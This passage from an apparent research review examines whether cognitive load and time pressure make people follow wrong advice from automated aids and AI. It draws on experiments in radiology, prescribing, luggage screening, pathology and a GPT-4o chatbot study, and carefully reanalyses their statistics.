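*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) did find something like a head start. It reports two online experiments, each with 46 members of the public who judged whether X-rays showed a fracture. Each image came with advice said to be from an AI or from people, and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was right about 60 to 65 per cent of the time. Participants agreed with wrong advice in 26 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 22 per cent in the second. Neither experiment had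 a condition without advice, so participants may have made some of these errors anyway.

Judging by the fitted model, people began closer to agreeing than to disagreeing. They also set slightly higher thresholds when the advice carried an AI label, so the label made them more cautious and a little slower. But the initial preference for agreeing is hard to interpret, because it was strong when the advice was wrong and tiny or reversed when the advice was right. Participants could not know whether the advice was right until they had examined the X-ray, so a preference formed beforehand cannot explain the difference. The estimate probably includes some effect of the image itself. The researchers in the air traffic experiments avoided this problem by not letting thresholds depend on the right answer.

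### Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model

These models describe single decisions that take a few seconds, so they do not explain why an operator checks carefully in her first week with an aid and hardly at all in her third month. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model that covers this longer period and treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional processes.

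The model begins with a person's complacency potential, which depends on her attitudes and experience and on features of the aid, such as its reliability and consistency. Whether this potential affects her behaviour depends on the situation, above all on how many other tasks compete for her attention. If it does, she either samples the evidence too rarely or looks at it without processing it properly. This has no consequence while the aid is right, but when the aid fails, she may make an omission or commission error.

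Two feedback loops then change the operator's tendency to skip checks over time. Each time she skips a check and the aid turns out to be right, she has saved effort without any harm, and she becomes a little more inclined to skip the next one. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. But when the aid fails and she notices the consequences, she becomes more wary and checks more.

A reliable aid triggers the first loop hundreds of times for each failure that could trigger the second, and a failure that nobody discovers has no effect. An operator who wrongly reports an airliner and hears nothing more will count the aid's label as another success.

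The Berlin evidence only partly fits the learned carelessness account. An early wrong diagnosis from the aid made students more careful, but they did not become careless again when their trust in the aid recovered, and a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them more careless. A single session may be too short for learned carelessness to develop.

Load has a clear role in this model because competing tasks turn a tendency into a failure of attention. Time pressure has no comparable role of its own. One can add it as another feature of the situation, but the model does not specify whether a hurried person with a single task would check less, process less or decide on weaker evidence.

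The model also leaves out people who take in the contradicting evidence and decide that the aid is more likely to be right. Their attention has not failed, so fewer tasks or a better display might not change what they do. They would need a reason to trust the aid less, such as an accurate figure for how often its "hostile" labels are wrong.

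## Multitasking and cognitive load

Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that people with many tasks will use an aid less carefully. There is good evidence that busy people overlook more of the problems an aid fails to report, but much less evidence that they follow more of its wrong advice, and the most direct experiments have not found this effect.

### Four ways to be busy

An air-defence operator's load can rise in several ways. Her commander may add a task by giving her a third patrol aircraft to talk to. The evidence about a track may become harder to assess if the aircraft leaves the air route and its code matches two scheduled flights. Someone may interrupt her while she is reading a display. She may also feel more strained, which depends on her training and last night's sleep as well as on the work.

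Goddard's review of automation bias grouped workload, task complexity and time constraints as conditions that strain mental resources, but they can affect the operator differently. With a third aircraft to monitor, she has a reason to look away from the second display, while a puzzling track may make her look at that display for longer. After an interruption, she may forget that she never finished the check.

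One difficult conversation can take more attention than three routine ones, so the number of tasks is not a reliable measure of cognitive load. Researchers therefore often add a simple task and time people's responses to it. The Berlin students, for example, had to click an icon, and a slow click suggests that a student had little capacity to spare.

Complexity has no agreed measure. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, counted the symptoms, test results, allergies, drugs and other items in each case, since any of them might affect whether a drug was safe. They also describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, who made a monitoring task more complex by showing raw numbers instead of dials with marked danger zones, so people had to remember the limits. Goddard had a panel of practitioners rate the difficulty of each case.

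A decision can also be hard to make but easy to check. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) use "verification complexity" to mean how hard it is to check an aid's advice. Verification complexity probably matters more for commission errors than how hard the decision is to make.

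Researchers usually measure felt load with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. Researchers then average the six ratings, sometimes with weights. Suppose an operator's ratings are 80, 10, 90, 70, 50 and 40, which average 57. If she gets more time for the same tasks and her time pressure rating drops to 30, the average falls to 47. Researchers therefore need the individual ratings, not just the average, to tell whether load comes from heavy tasks or short deadlines.

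How much load people feel also depends on how they use the aid. An operator could make her shift less tiring by never opening the second display to check the aid's advice. Manzey and colleagues found that students with an aid reported less load than students without one and did better on their secondary tasks, but 18 of the 42 students with the aid later followed its wrong diagnosis. A low load rating may mean that someone has spare capacity to check the advice, or that she has stopped checking it.

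### Failures that busy people miss

The best-known evidence that load affects how well people monitor automation comes from a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports two experiments with 40 people in total, who worked for four 30-minute sessions. In one experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. They caught 33 per cent when the system's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, and 82 per cent when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. This gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the other experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

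Extra tasks lowered people's performance by less than 20 percentage points when the system's reliability varied, but by more than 60 when it was constant. The larger drop seems to have required both other tasks and a system that gave people little reason to look back at the gauges. The single-task figures come from different participants, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The automation in these experiments failed repeatedly, whereas a real system might fail once in years. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail only once in a session. About half of the people doing several tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it happened late in the session than when it happened early.

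Professionals miss such failures too. In 2001, Scott Galster and Parasuraman reported that experienced pilots handling several tasks detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated monitor was helping them than when they watched the engines themselves. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict in heavy traffic, fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the aid.

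All of these are omission errors. Nothing on the screen alerted the pilots or controllers to a problem, so they could find out only by looking at the right place at the right time. A person with more tasks looks there less often. A wrong "hostile" label, by contrast, draws the operator's attention to the track, so she knows when and what to check. The experiments on missed failures can't show whether she will check, because the automation in them did not give people wrong advice to follow.

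### The 70 per cent threshold

In a 2007 analysis, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies of diagnostic aids that sometimes gave wrong advice. People's performance rose roughly in a straight line with the aid's reliability, and below about 70 per cent reliability they did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability made more difference when the workload was heavy. Wickens and Dixon inferred that busy people depend on even a poor aid so that they can protect their performance on other tasks.

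If so, load can cause over-reliance, because people below the threshold would have done better to ignore the aid. But the analysis combines missed problems with false alarms, so it does not show how much of the harm came from commission errors.

The threshold is also an average over particular tasks and shouldn't be used as a general safety limit. An operator who classifies 60 per cent of tracks correctly on her own could improve by following an aid that is right 65 per cent of the time. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, she would make more errors by always following an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time.

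Relying on an imperfect aid is often sensible for a busy person. In experiments that Ewart de Visser and Parasuraman published in 2011, people supervised several unmanned air and ground vehicles on simulated reconnaissance missions, with an aid that recognised targets imperfectly. People and the aid together did better than either alone, and the aid was useful even when the task load was high. Taking the aid away from overloaded operators to prevent commission errors might therefore increase total errors.

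### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

The most direct evidence on commission errors comes from the 120 medical students who prescribed drugs with the help of alerts. Each student handled nine cases. The simple cases, with three drugs, had six pieces of information in all, and the complex ones, with eight drugs, had 17. In some of the simple cases, a new task interrupted the students when they opened the drug reference. They had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before continuing.

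The table gives the share of students who left out a harmless drug that they should have prescribed.

| Type of case | No alerts | Wrong alert | Added by the wrong alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.3% | 69.2% | 65.8 points |
| Simple, with interruption | 6.0% | 59.5% | 53.5 points |
| Complex | 12.5% | 64.2% | 51.7 points |

Wrong alerts misled most students in every condition, but Lyell and colleagues found no sign that complexity or interruptions increased these errors. The commission error rate was 5 percentage points lower in complex cases than in simple ones. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 17 points to a rise of about 7. Complexity might therefore have increased commission errors slightly, but probably not by much.

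The last column seems to show that complexity made students less susceptible to wrong alerts. Even without alerts, they left out harmless drugs more often in complex cases, so the alerts increased these omissions by less. I wouldn't rely on this 14-point reduction, because a similar rough calculation gives a range from almost zero to 28 points.

Lyell and colleagues suspect that their complex cases were not hard enough. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 46 per cent of simple cases and 48 per cent of complex ones, so by that measure the two were about equally difficult. The interruptions may also have been too mild. Students had ample time to resume their work, and half-finished orders stayed on the screen, showing where they had stopped. Interruptions came only when a student opened the drug reference, so they could not affect students who never opened it.

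A later analysis of the prescribing experiment makes the first of these explanations less convincing. In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera reported that complex cases clearly increased students' cognitive load, but students who made omission errors, whether they received incorrect alerts or no alerts, reported lower load than students who avoided these errors.

This is probably because careful work is demanding. A student who compares every drug with the patient's history has more to think about than one who skims the list. To learn how extra work affects people, researchers therefore have to give some people more work than others and compare the results. They cannot learn this by comparing the load ratings of those who made errors with the ratings of those who didn't.

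General practitioners showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Goddard. According to Lyell and colleagues, harder cases made the doctors less accurate when they had no advice, but did not affect how often they made commission errors. Bailey and Scerbo, however, found that people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex. Their participants had to keep watching for problems and remember the limits, whereas the students and doctors received advice about a specific drug and could check it when it appeared.

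Partly because of the 1993 flight simulation, many researchers had believed that automation bias occurs only when people multitask. Lyell and Coiera found in their review that it also occurs in single tasks, mostly when people must make a diagnosis and the advice is complicated to check. They concluded that the bias is associated with cognitive load, not only with multitasking.

Clear cases of the bias in single tasks are enough to refute the older view. The link with load is less certain. Lyell and Coiera noted that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Tasks that are complicated to check also differ from simple monitoring in many other ways, so comparisons between studies can't show that load causes the bias.

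### Tired operators who check more

If people check less because they are short of mental resources, they should check less after a night without sleep. The Berlin group's sleep-loss experiment suggests the opposite, although *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) lists fatigue, along with task overload and complexity, as a factor that worsens complacency.

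Thirty-two students worked on the simulated spacecraft once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to test the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent during the day. They also took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

In the second session, the aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The daytime students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 61.5 per cent of the readings they needed for that fault, while those who rejected it had opened all of them.

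With this extra care, students responded more slowly to the icon as the night went on, and they rated the work as more demanding than during the day. The researchers explain this with psychologist Robert Hockey's theory that tired or stressed people protect their most important goal and let less important ones slip.

In an earlier study by Hockey and his co-workers, sleep-deprived people in a similar simulation maintained their performance on the main task, but gathered information in less demanding ways and did worse on side tasks. Both results fit the theory if people check more when they regard checking as part of the main task and less when they regard it as an extra. For example, an operator might keep checking if she thinks her job is to identify aircraft correctly, but stop if she thinks it is to clear tracks quickly.

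Sleep loss differs from a heavier workload, and the Berlin researchers suggest that their result may hold only when the workload is fairly low. They also suggest that students may have checked more partly to keep themselves awake. A tired operator with eleven tracks and two radio calls might have no time for extra checks. Still, the experiment shows that people with fewer resources do not always check less.

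### Military aviators under high demand

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) of the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory tested 17 Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators monitored a system, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources, all at once. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on that task dropped too far.

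Aviators reported a higher load when they followed these prompts (20.8 on average) than when they did not (15.9). The more they used the automation, the better they performed, but they did not find the work any less demanding. They used it about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent.

This could mean that busy people don't adjust to an aid's reliability, but five minutes is a short time to notice the difference. The aviators always had four tasks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more selective with only one.

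Ranes and colleagues also varied the order of easier and harder periods, which made no difference to how much the aviators used the automation. This was a weak test of load because, assuming the periods were equally long, average difficulty differed little between the two orders. The levels were 3, 9, 6, 9 and 3 in one order (average 6) and 9, 3, 9, 6 and 9 in the other (average 7.2).

Following a prompt in this experiment was not a commission error, because the prompt offered help with a task and contained no claim that could be false. Less reliable automation differed only in responding more slowly and keeping to looser performance limits. An aviator who accepts help when overloaded may be using automation as its designers intended, so accepting it is weak evidence of whether the same aviator would accept a false "hostile" label.

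### What remains for commission errors

The evidence that load increases commission errors is therefore mostly indirect. Busy people look less often at what an aid is supposed to monitor, they seem to depend on aids that are too unreliable to help them, and the aviators accepted more prompts when their workload felt high. Busy people might plausibly also accept more wrong advice, especially when checking it means leaving another urgent task. The prescribing students never faced that choice, since they had one patient at a time and no competing work apart from the brief interruptions.

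High error rates in other experiments do not establish that multitasking increases commission errors. The students in Skitka's and the Berlin experiments had several tasks and often followed wrong advice, but the researchers did not vary the number of tasks, so it is unknown how often the same students would have followed it with only one. In the air traffic experiment, researchers compared people with and without an extra call-sign task, and the advice had, if anything, a weaker direct effect on those with the extra task. But that was a single light task, and they had time to slow down.

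A convincing test of whether extra tasks strengthen the effect of wrong advice would have to be large. Suppose that wrong advice raises the error rate from 10 to 50 per cent among people with one task, and from 15 to 65 per cent among people with three. The extra tasks increase the effect of the advice from 40 to 50 points. If each person makes only one critical decision, as in the Berlin experiments, researchers would need about 545 people in each of four groups, or nearly 2,200 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that 10-point difference. They would need fewer people if each made several decisions, but people who receive wrong advice often enough will learn to expect it.

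Research on cognitive load and current AI is at an early stage. Glinkowski, in a student project at Delft University of Technology, notes that less is known about how load affects people's evaluation of AI-generated misinformation than about how it affects their performance in general. *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026) is an experiment registered in August in which each participant completes eight reasoning and decision tasks of varying difficulty, with AI recommendations that are sometimes wrong.

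Cao's design examines task difficulty, not the number of tasks. If participants' accuracy differs more between right and wrong recommendations on hard tasks, wrong advice may have done more harm there, or right advice may have done more good. Because every task comes with a recommendation, distinguishing these explanations would require a group that attempts the same tasks without the AI.

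## Time pressure

In several experiments, hurried people gave more weight to an aid's advice than unhurried people did. There is much less evidence that they followed more of its wrong advice, and a large experiment with a language model found no increase. The results conflict partly because researchers applied the pressure at different points in the decision and measured different things.

### Four ways to run short of time

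An air-defence operator can come under time pressure in several ways. She may face a hard deadline because an aircraft will be within range of the base in forty seconds, after which a decision is useless. Her screen may count down the seconds she has for each track. Her commander may tell her to work faster without setting a limit. Or tracks may arrive faster than she can clear them, so a queue builds up.

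The effect of a hard deadline depends on what happens when it passes. If no answer means "hold fire", an operator who runs out of time can't make a commission error, although she may let an attacker through. If the machine's label stands unless she changes it, every wrong label she doesn't reach in time takes effect. Experimenters also have to decide how to count late answers, and their choice can change the kinds of error they find.

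A countdown gives the operator one more thing to look at, and it may hurry her even when she has enough time. An instruction to hurry leaves her to decide how much accuracy to give up. With a queue, she can still take as long as she likes over any one track, but the others have to wait while she checks it. This makes a reliable aid more attractive, because she can spend the time it saves on the next track.

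Many experiments set a time limit for each case, which is easy to control. Rosbach and colleagues, who did this with pathologists, point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens, not from a time limit on each one. The same is probably true of many operations rooms. People working through a queue can save time on easy cases and use it on hard ones, which a fixed limit of ten seconds per case prevents.

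### What a rise in errors can show

Time pressure makes people worse at most tasks even without an aid. More errors on wrongly labelled tracks therefore suggest that wrong advice has become more influential only if errors rise more than they do in the manual baseline. As the accumulation example showed, they don't have to.

Greater reliance on an aid also does not necessarily mean worse performance. Suppose an aid labels 950 of 1,000 tracks correctly, and time pressure raises the share of its labels that the operator follows from 80 to 90 per cent, equally for right and wrong labels. She then follows 5 more wrong labels and 95 more right ones, so she makes more commission errors but far fewer errors overall. Her total score would hide the increase in commission errors, so experimenters who study them have to report the cases with wrong advice separately.

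### Hurried people who relied more

Early evidence that time pressure increases reliance on automation came from simple target-detection tasks. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of a diagnostic aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People depended on the aid more when they had less time, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable but worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

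The second result may reflect over-reliance on the aid, but time pressure could also have lowered performance without making people rely on the aid more. Rice and colleagues varied two factors, but not whether people had an aid.

Stephen Rice and David Keller published a related experiment in the same year. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises the results. People with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid, and they did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and they did as well as the aid or better. Those who did better must have rejected some of the aid's wrong advice, so they were not simply copying it.

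Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Complying with the aid under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. This makes sense, because someone who can see a target at a glance has little to gain from an aid, however reliable.

People who comply with an automated aid under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure eases. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) reports an experiment in which 72 students used an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Some were hurried in both sessions, some in one and some in neither. Students who had been hurried in the first session did just as well in the second when they had more time, and they kept complying with the aid. The habit was useful because the aid was so reliable, but a crew that learns it in fast-paced exercises may keep it even when there is plenty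 of time to check or the aid becomes less reliable.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence on wrong advice in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors choosing a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. The alien's symptoms and a set of on-screen rules determined the right choice, so participants could detect a wrong AI recommendation by working through the rules. Some participants had no AI, some saw its recommendation and a short explanation before deciding, some saw these only after giving their own answer, and some got a random mixture of these arrangements. Participants under time pressure saw two timers, one for the whole session and one to hurry them through each decision.

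In the first experiment, 159 people worked for four blocks of five minutes, with timers in every other block. The timers changed people's behaviour when they first appeared, but after that it stayed much the same, even when the timers were gone. This resembles the lasting habit in the target-detection study. It also suggests that experiments that alternate high and low pressure for the same people can underestimate the effect of time pressure, because the first hurried block may influence everything that follows.

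For their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore assigned each of 316 people to work either with or without time pressure for a single 20-minute block. Under pressure, people over-relied on the recommendation more, and answered faster, when they saw it first than when they worked with the other arrangements. The researchers did not see this difference among people working without pressure.

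This is the clearest result supporting the hypothesis that hurry produces commission errors, but it has two limitations. First, a difference found in one group but not another is weaker evidence than a direct comparison showing that the two differences are unequal. Second, the instructions encouraged participants to treat as many aliens as possible while staying accurate. Following the AI left them time to treat more aliens, so some may have accepted an occasional mistake in order to reach a higher total.

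In both experiments, people who over-relied more on the machine in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second half. A commander might learn more about who will follow wrong advice from an hour of recorded decisions than from the questionnaires on complacency.

### Luggage, letters and the order of advice

Rieger and Manzey (2022) looked for the same increase and mostly did not find it. They asked people to inspect X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they inspected the bag. In the other, they inspected the bag first, then saw the advice and made a final decision.

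When the advice came first, time pressure reduced performance whether or not people had an aid, but when the advice came second, it did so only among people without one. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, unlike in Rice and Keller's study. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have done.

By the baseline rule, the first result is no evidence that time pressure made the aid more harmful. It doesn't prove the opposite either, because the researchers compared overall performance. If people under time pressure followed more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, the gains and losses could have cancelled out. The second result is easier to interpret because the short time limit applied to people's own inspection, and later advice could make up for what they had missed.

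In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much of each bag people inspected under time pressure. Participants saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second before a grey cover hid it. They then used a mouse to move a small window over the image, which let the computer record how much they had inspected. The 45 people in the final sample had either 5 or 10 seconds for each bag. For half of the bags, they first saw advice from an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time.

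People judged 90.4 per cent of the bags correctly when they had 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent when they had 5 seconds. They searched less of the bags that contained no weapon when they had less time, and also when they had the aid. But the two effects did not compound each other, and hurried people did not depend on the aid more than unhurried people did on any measure.

The aid was unreliable. In each block of 60 bags, it missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms, wrongly flagging 27 per cent of the harmless bags. Across both time limits, people judged 88.3 per cent of bags correctly without the aid and 86.3 per cent with it. The reported averages imply that they called about 13 per cent of harmless bags dangerous without the aid and 17 per cent with it. If the aid's correct advice did not make people flag harmless bags, its wrong advice must have misled them on at least 15 per cent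 of the harmless bags it flagged.

In Rieger and colleagues' bag-screening study, time pressure raised the share of harmless bags that participants called dangerous, a commission error, by 4.0 percentage points and the share of weapons they missed by 9.4 points. Misses may have risen more partly because Rieger and colleagues counted late answers as "no threat".

They suggest that earlier studies found more dependence because the time limits were much tighter, which may have left people little choice but to use the aid. They also note that their own participants had good reason not to depend on an aid that was less accurate than they were.

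In two later experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for particular letters in a simulated medical image, with or without a highly reliable aid, and again recorded what people uncovered. Time pressure made people without the aid worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but did not have this effect on people with the aid. People also searched less under time pressure and when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that people followed the aid's advice without checking it thoroughly.

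The aid protected people from the effects of time pressure, probably because they relied on it more. That reliance would produce errors on the few images where the aid was wrong. But people with the aid still did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had. They must have lost more by overruling it when it was right than they gained by correcting its mistakes, so telling them to be more sceptical could have made their results worse.

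*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports an experiment that separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after an AI's suggestion. In tasks involving spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects were in a picture, people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer to form the first answer depended on the task, and people tended to keep that answer.

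People who answer before seeing the advice need time to compare it with their own reasoning and change their minds, whereas people who see the advice first need time to reject it. If time runs out, the first group keeps its own answers. For the second group, Swaroop and colleagues describe the advice as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust as they think, and they expect hurried people to stop adjusting too early. Cao and colleagues' result is consistent with this if the anchor is the person's own first answer.

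### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, using an AI that made real mistakes rather than scripted ones. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. This percentage matters because some genetic tests on a tumour are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour cells. Experts often disagree about it because they judge it by eye.

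Each expert assessed 20 images alone, then assessed them again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. In each round, ten of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. For the analysis of wrong decisions, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level that one type of DNA sequencing requires.

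The experts made 560 assessments with the AI, 280 with a countdown and 280 without. In 38 of them (about 7 per cent), an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold alone moved to the wrong side when the AI gave wrong advice. In 29 others, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one. Of the 38 negative consultations, 19 occurred with a countdown and 19 without.

Pressure therefore did not increase these errors in the sample, but 19 is a small number. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, which treats the assessments as independent, runs from a 4-percentage-point fall to a 4-point rise. The true rate under pressure could plausibly be more than 50 per cent higher.

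The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure, based on absolute distances, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017).

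The experts may have been sensible to give the AI more weight under the countdown, though Rosbach and colleagues read this as a stronger bias. Without the AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. The best weighted average of two independent estimates weights each in inverse proportion to its squared error. The experts' squared error rose by roughly 27 per cent, while the AI's did not change. If 0.41 was the right weight for the AI without a countdown, the right weight with one would be about 0.47, and the experts gave it 0.48.

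The increase may also come partly from how the researchers measured it. The expert's first estimate was two weeks old and, for the hurried images, apparently also made in a hurry. A rushed estimate is a worse predictor of the same expert's later judgment, so a statistical model will put less weight on it and more on the AI, even if the AI has no more influence than before.

The reported harm from pressure is less certain. Final estimates were wrong by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 negative consultations without a countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 with one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, errors varied widely within each group, and the 8.4-point difference has a rough confidence interval of about −4 to 21. Across all images, the experts' average error with the AI rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 points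 under pressure, a smaller rise than without the AI.

A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also reports that the weight experts gave to advice rose under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55. It appears to use the same 560 assessments, so it is not independent confirmation. Although the experts were less accurate under pressure, the paper adds that their confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

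### A chatbot and a thirty-second limit

In the most informative experiment with a language model, Shaw and Nave (2026, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave people seven short puzzles that each invite a particular wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a coat and a scarf cost £110 together, and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. Many people say that the scarf costs £10, but it costs £5. Anyone who doubts an answer can check it with simple arithmetic.

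Participants could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. In the first study, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on just over half of the problems, and they followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong answers it gave them.

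That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without it also often gave a wrong answer. They were right 45.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for people whose chatbot was wrong. The difference of 14 points includes problems on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot's errors had no effect on those problems, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points where people consulted it. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

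In the second study, 485 people solved seven problems, six with access to the chatbot and one without it as a baseline. A countdown gave 228 of them 30 seconds per problem, and late answers counted as wrong. The other 257 had no time limit. Shaw and Nave expected the limit to make people rely more on the chatbot. The "regular users" in the table are the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice.

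| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | −14.3 points |
| Correct with a right chatbot, regular users | 80.0% | 71.3% | −8.7 points |
| Correct with a wrong chatbot, regular users | 20.4% | 12.1% | −8.3 points |
| Right answers followed when consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% | −12.9 points |
| Wrong answers followed when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% | −2.3 points |

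People under a time limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without one. The time limit made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but it reduced accuracy more when they had no chatbot. This comparison is slightly unfair because people given wrong answers had little accuracy left to lose, even without a time limit. Odds are less affected by this floor, and a wrong chatbot cut the odds of a right answer to about a quarter of the baseline in both time conditions (ratios of 0.25 and 0.28). Time pressure did not strengthen the effect of wrong advice on either measure.

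The hurried participants followed the chatbot's correct answers less often, which is unexpected if time pressure makes people defer. A likely reason is that using the chatbot took time. They had 30 seconds to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer, and some may have run out of time before they could use the reply. A red "hostile" label takes almost no time to read, so an operator would not face this obstacle.

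Public accounts of the study are more alarming. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion column in the Stanford Daily, Gupta (2026) wrote that the time limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI rather than overriding it. According to the abstract of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, time pressure shifted baseline performance but did not remove the pattern.

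The tripling comes from an analysis in which Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies and sorted the cases where someone consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer into three outcomes. In the next table, the shares without time pressure are approximate because they are derived from the changes reported in the paper.

| Outcome after consulting a wrong chatbot | No time pressure | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
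| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

Shaw and Nave compared people who followed the chatbot with people who rejected it and answered correctly. Those odds rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, and their model put the increase at 3.19 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. Nearly all of the increase comes from the fall in correct rejections from 18 to 6 per cent. If the comparison includes everyone who rejected the chatbot's answer, the odds of following it rose only from about 3.2 to 1 to 4 to 1. In the second study alone, they fell slightly. (The pooled table puts following under pressure at 80 per cent and the second study puts it at 72, perhaps because the two analyses treat late answers differently.)

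The data therefore support the abstract on the main question. Gupta repeated a real statistic but omitted that a rejection counted only if the person then found the right answer. A reader could easily conclude that hurried people were three times as likely to follow wrong advice, which is impossible when three-quarters of people already follow it.

Time pressure did reduce people's ability to replace a wrong answer with a right one. A participant who suspected that the scarf did not cost £10 still had to work out its actual price. In the simplest case, the air-defence operator would not have this problem, because an aircraft that is not hostile is harmless, so doubt alone would be enough to stop her. She would face the same difficulty as the participants if the aid had offered one of twenty possible diagnoses.

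People's motivation made more difference than the time limit. In a third study, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each problem whether they had been correct. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. Because the study combined payment with feedback, it can't show which of them mattered, but it shows that people could reject more wrong answers than they usually did.

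### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in how accurate the aid was compared with the person explain some of the disagreement. Hurried people had good reason to follow an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time, especially when targets were hard to find, but little reason to follow the luggage aid, which was less accurate than they were. A deadline makes people less accurate but leaves a machine's advice as good as before, so one would expect people who use an aid well to rely on it somewhat more under time pressure. The pathologists' behaviour fits that description closely.

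The order of events matters at least as much. People seem to keep whichever answer is already in place when time gets short. In the alien puzzles, over-reliance rose under time pressure when the AI's recommendation came first. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, people answered first, and a short time to reconsider helped to preserve their answer. When the Berlin researchers rushed only the first inspection and then showed the advice, the aid made up for the lost time. However, the luggage experiments with advice first showed no sign of greater dependence, which this explanation does not account for. Nobody has yet varied both the order of advice and the position of the deadline and reported separate results for wrong advice.

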